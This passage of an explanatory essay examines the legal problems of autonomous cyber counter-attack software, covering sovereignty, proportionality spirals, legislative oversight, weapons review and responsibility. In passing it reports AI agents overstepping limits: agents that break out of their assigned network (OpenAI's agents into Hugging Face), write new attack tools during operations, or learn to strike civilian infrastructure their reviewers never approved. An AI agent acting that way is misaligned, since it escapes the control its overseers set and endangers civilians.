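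Governments also disagree about sovereignty. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates their sovereignty. New Zealand doesn't treat every intrusion as a violation, and the UK doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break. Engineers could program Chaos to follow the strictest view, but it then couldn't enter many of the machines it was built to disrupt.

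If Chaos causes serious enough damage in state B by mistake, state A has still violated B's sovereignty, because a violation does not require intent. A state breaches the separate ban on intervention in another state's affairs only if it means to coerce.

Haataja concludes that automatic counter-attack is harder to keep lawful than a planned offensive operation. Stuxnet's makers knew their target in detail, so the worm did no damage in the other countries it spread to. They knew in advance what they were choosing to do, but this didn't make Stuxnet lawful, since lawyers generally regard the damage in Iran as a use of force. The owner of Chaos, by contrast, would not know its target until the attack began.

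### Speed and proportionality

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020), law professor Peter Margulies thinks the law should sometimes allow a very fast response, such as when a country's power grid is under all-out attack. The victim may have no time to check whether its firewalls have held, so Margulies would let it test them beforehand and set its software to respond based on those tests. If the victim instead finds malicious emails at a power plant, it has time to search the network and warn the staff, and an immediate use of force would be unlawful.

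This is reasonable for the rare attack that unfolds in seconds. But advance tests can only cover attacks the testers thought of, so the software should also have to confirm during an attack that blocking is failing.

Margulies would also give victims a "margin of appreciation", or some leeway in how strongly they respond. He draws on a 1978 arbitration between France and the United States. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the US threatened to block all of Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that the threat was not "clearly disproportionate", since proportionality can only be judged approximately. Margulies argues that a state whose defence plant suffers a damaging cyberattack could likewise attack several of the enemy's defence plants, but not the enemy's whole power grid.

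Leeway in judging proportionality is riskier when software uses it. If two countries' programs each respond 20% more strongly than the last blow and treat that as proportionate, the tenth response will be about six times as strong as the first blow (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A country has no legal right to retaliate against a lawful countermeasure, but its software may classify the countermeasure as a new attack. The two airlines' governments, by contrast, had time to stop and go to arbitration.

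Some scholars consider such fears exaggerated, because cyber conflicts have rarely escalated. Deeks reports one proposed explanation, that a state wanting to retaliate often has no suitable way into its opponent's systems. That obstacle looks weaker now that AI agents can take over a hardened test network by themselves.

In return for the leeway, Margulies would require states to map an opponent's network in advance, use one system to monitor another, help repair damage to third parties, and regularly review how their agents perform. The repairs would help Snowden's hospital, provided it could wait for them. The mapping raises a legal problem, because on the French and Iranian view, entering a network to map it would itself violate sovereignty.

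### Democratic control

Deeks is more concerned about who decides. Many constitutions give the legislature some say over the use of force, but a legislature can't debate a counter-attack that is over in a second. The US military must report certain cyber operations to Congress within 48 hours, by which time two automated systems could have attacked each other thousands of times.

Legislators may not know what they are overseeing. Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations. In 2013 the US government admitted that it had misdescribed a telephone surveillance programme to the court supervising it, partly because the NSA had no shared understanding of how the technology worked.

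If autonomy is control applied in advance, as McFarland argues, legislators must also exercise their control in advance. Deeks proposes that they define when the military may use such software, against whom and with what effects, and require hard stops on escalation. They could also require its effects to be reversible and appoint independent experts with security clearance to check compliance. Engineers must write the software's rules before a crisis, and Deeks sees this as an opportunity for diplomats and civilian lawyers to influence those rules while there is still time.

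Advance approval has limits, though. A legislator who votes for "proportionate responses to Russian attacks" has not considered specific cases such as the hospital. Deeks also notes that if a law allows automatic responses only against named countries, other states may make their attacks appear to come from one of those countries.

### Whether software would make fewer mistakes

People also make serious mistakes in cyber operations. Snowden told Wired that in 2012 the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to hack it, temporarily crippling internet access in Syria. A well-designed agent doesn't get tired or angry, and could check every target against a list of hospitals, however urgent the attack seemed. Deeks adds that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a human decision.

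These advantages apply to rules that somebody can write down. They help less with judging whether an attack is what it seems, and people on the Swedish cyber range recognised false alerts much better than the trained software defenders did. Software can also repeat a mistake far faster than a person could. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how well people and software choose counter-attacks, so the claim that agents would err less remains untested.

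The argument is stronger for software that can block an attack than for software that can launch one. A program that blocks strikes on listed hospitals prevents some human errors, and its own errors usually only delay an operation. McFarland suggests that a cyber weapon might find possible targets by itself but need human confirmation before attacking them.

### The Pentagon's directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The scope clause of the 2012 edition excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", although an automatic counter-attack seems to fit the directive's description of such weapons. Haataja still described this exclusion as US policy in 2024. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, the drafters left cyber capabilities out because they were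 short of time and the subject was already complicated.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the exclusion would cover a programme like MonsterMind. The department's best-known policy on autonomous weapons therefore gives the public no assurance about autonomous cyber weapons. International law would still apply to such a programme, and classified rules may too.

### Legal review of software that changes

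Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether using a new weapon would break the law before they adopt it. The US has not joined but reviews its weapons anyway. In these reviews, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

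The last question is usually the hardest to answer for a cyber capability, because reviewers need to know how the software recognises its target, whether it can spread, what else depends on the target, and whether an operator can stop it. Lawyers also disagree about which cyber capabilities count as weapons, so a state might skip the review by calling its software something other than a weapon.

A legal review covers only the version of the software that the lawyers examined. If the software keeps learning, the review can go out of date overnight, as the CAGE defenders' tests could. Suppose reviewers approve an agent that disrupts one type of military server, and it later learns that disabling a data centre that civilians also use works faster. Its purpose is the same, but it now threatens civilians whom the reviewers never considered.

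Freezing the policy solves only part of this problem. The Astra models wrote new tools during their attacks without any change to their policies, so reviewers could not have examined those tools beforehand. Reviewing fixed limits outside the model, such as a list of permitted targets, and requiring a new review before anyone loosens them would be more practical. Haataja also suggests making the software erase itself after a set time, which would at least limit the time in which it could drift from what the lawyers approved.

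### Who is responsible for the harm

A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous agent to kill civilians commits a war crime, just as with any other weapon. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent chooses an unlawful target that its commander neither intended nor expected. In Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose applying command responsibility, under which commanders are criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. They argue that an autonomous weapon works within a system of command much as a soldier does.

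This would give commanders a strong reason to supervise their agents. But software, unlike a soldier, cannot intend a crime or be punished for one. Haataja treats such software as a tool, and on that view there is no subordinate whose crime the commander failed to prevent. A court might find it simpler to ask whether the commander used the tool recklessly, although the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge.

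Abhimanyu George Jain, in another chapter, accepts that criminal law will sometimes find nobody guilty. If poor training or a design flaw caused the harm, Jain thinks that convicting a soldier who lacked a guilty mind would be unfair and that the warring party should answer for it instead. Jain compares this with NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after which a committee advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because the targeting process had failed. The warring party's responsibility is easier to prove than an individual's guilt, but the officials who approved a carelessly developed system may face no personal consequences.

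War crimes law applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover a MonsterMind counter-attack in peacetime unless the counter-attack started an armed conflict. The law of state responsibility applies in peacetime and in armed conflict. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that courts and governments should judge AI-driven cyber operations by their effects, their causes and what a state could reasonably have foreseen. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a model acted, but they can ask whether the state tested and supervised it. States are also responsible for what their armed forces and agencies do when they exceed their orders.

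Marques would not excuse a state if an attacker tricked its agent with a well-known method, such as corrupting its training data. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might break the link between the state and the harm. This standard should become stricter as incidents accumulate. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, a government could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee an agent leaving its assigned network.

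Haataja's reading is stricter still, because a state that causes serious enough damage breaks the rules on force and sovereignty even if nobody foresaw the interaction that caused it. The difference would matter to a government whose agent caused such damage despite thorough testing. Under either standard, the hospital's government would first have to prove who carried out the attack, and the attacker may have routed the counter-attack through somebody else's machines.
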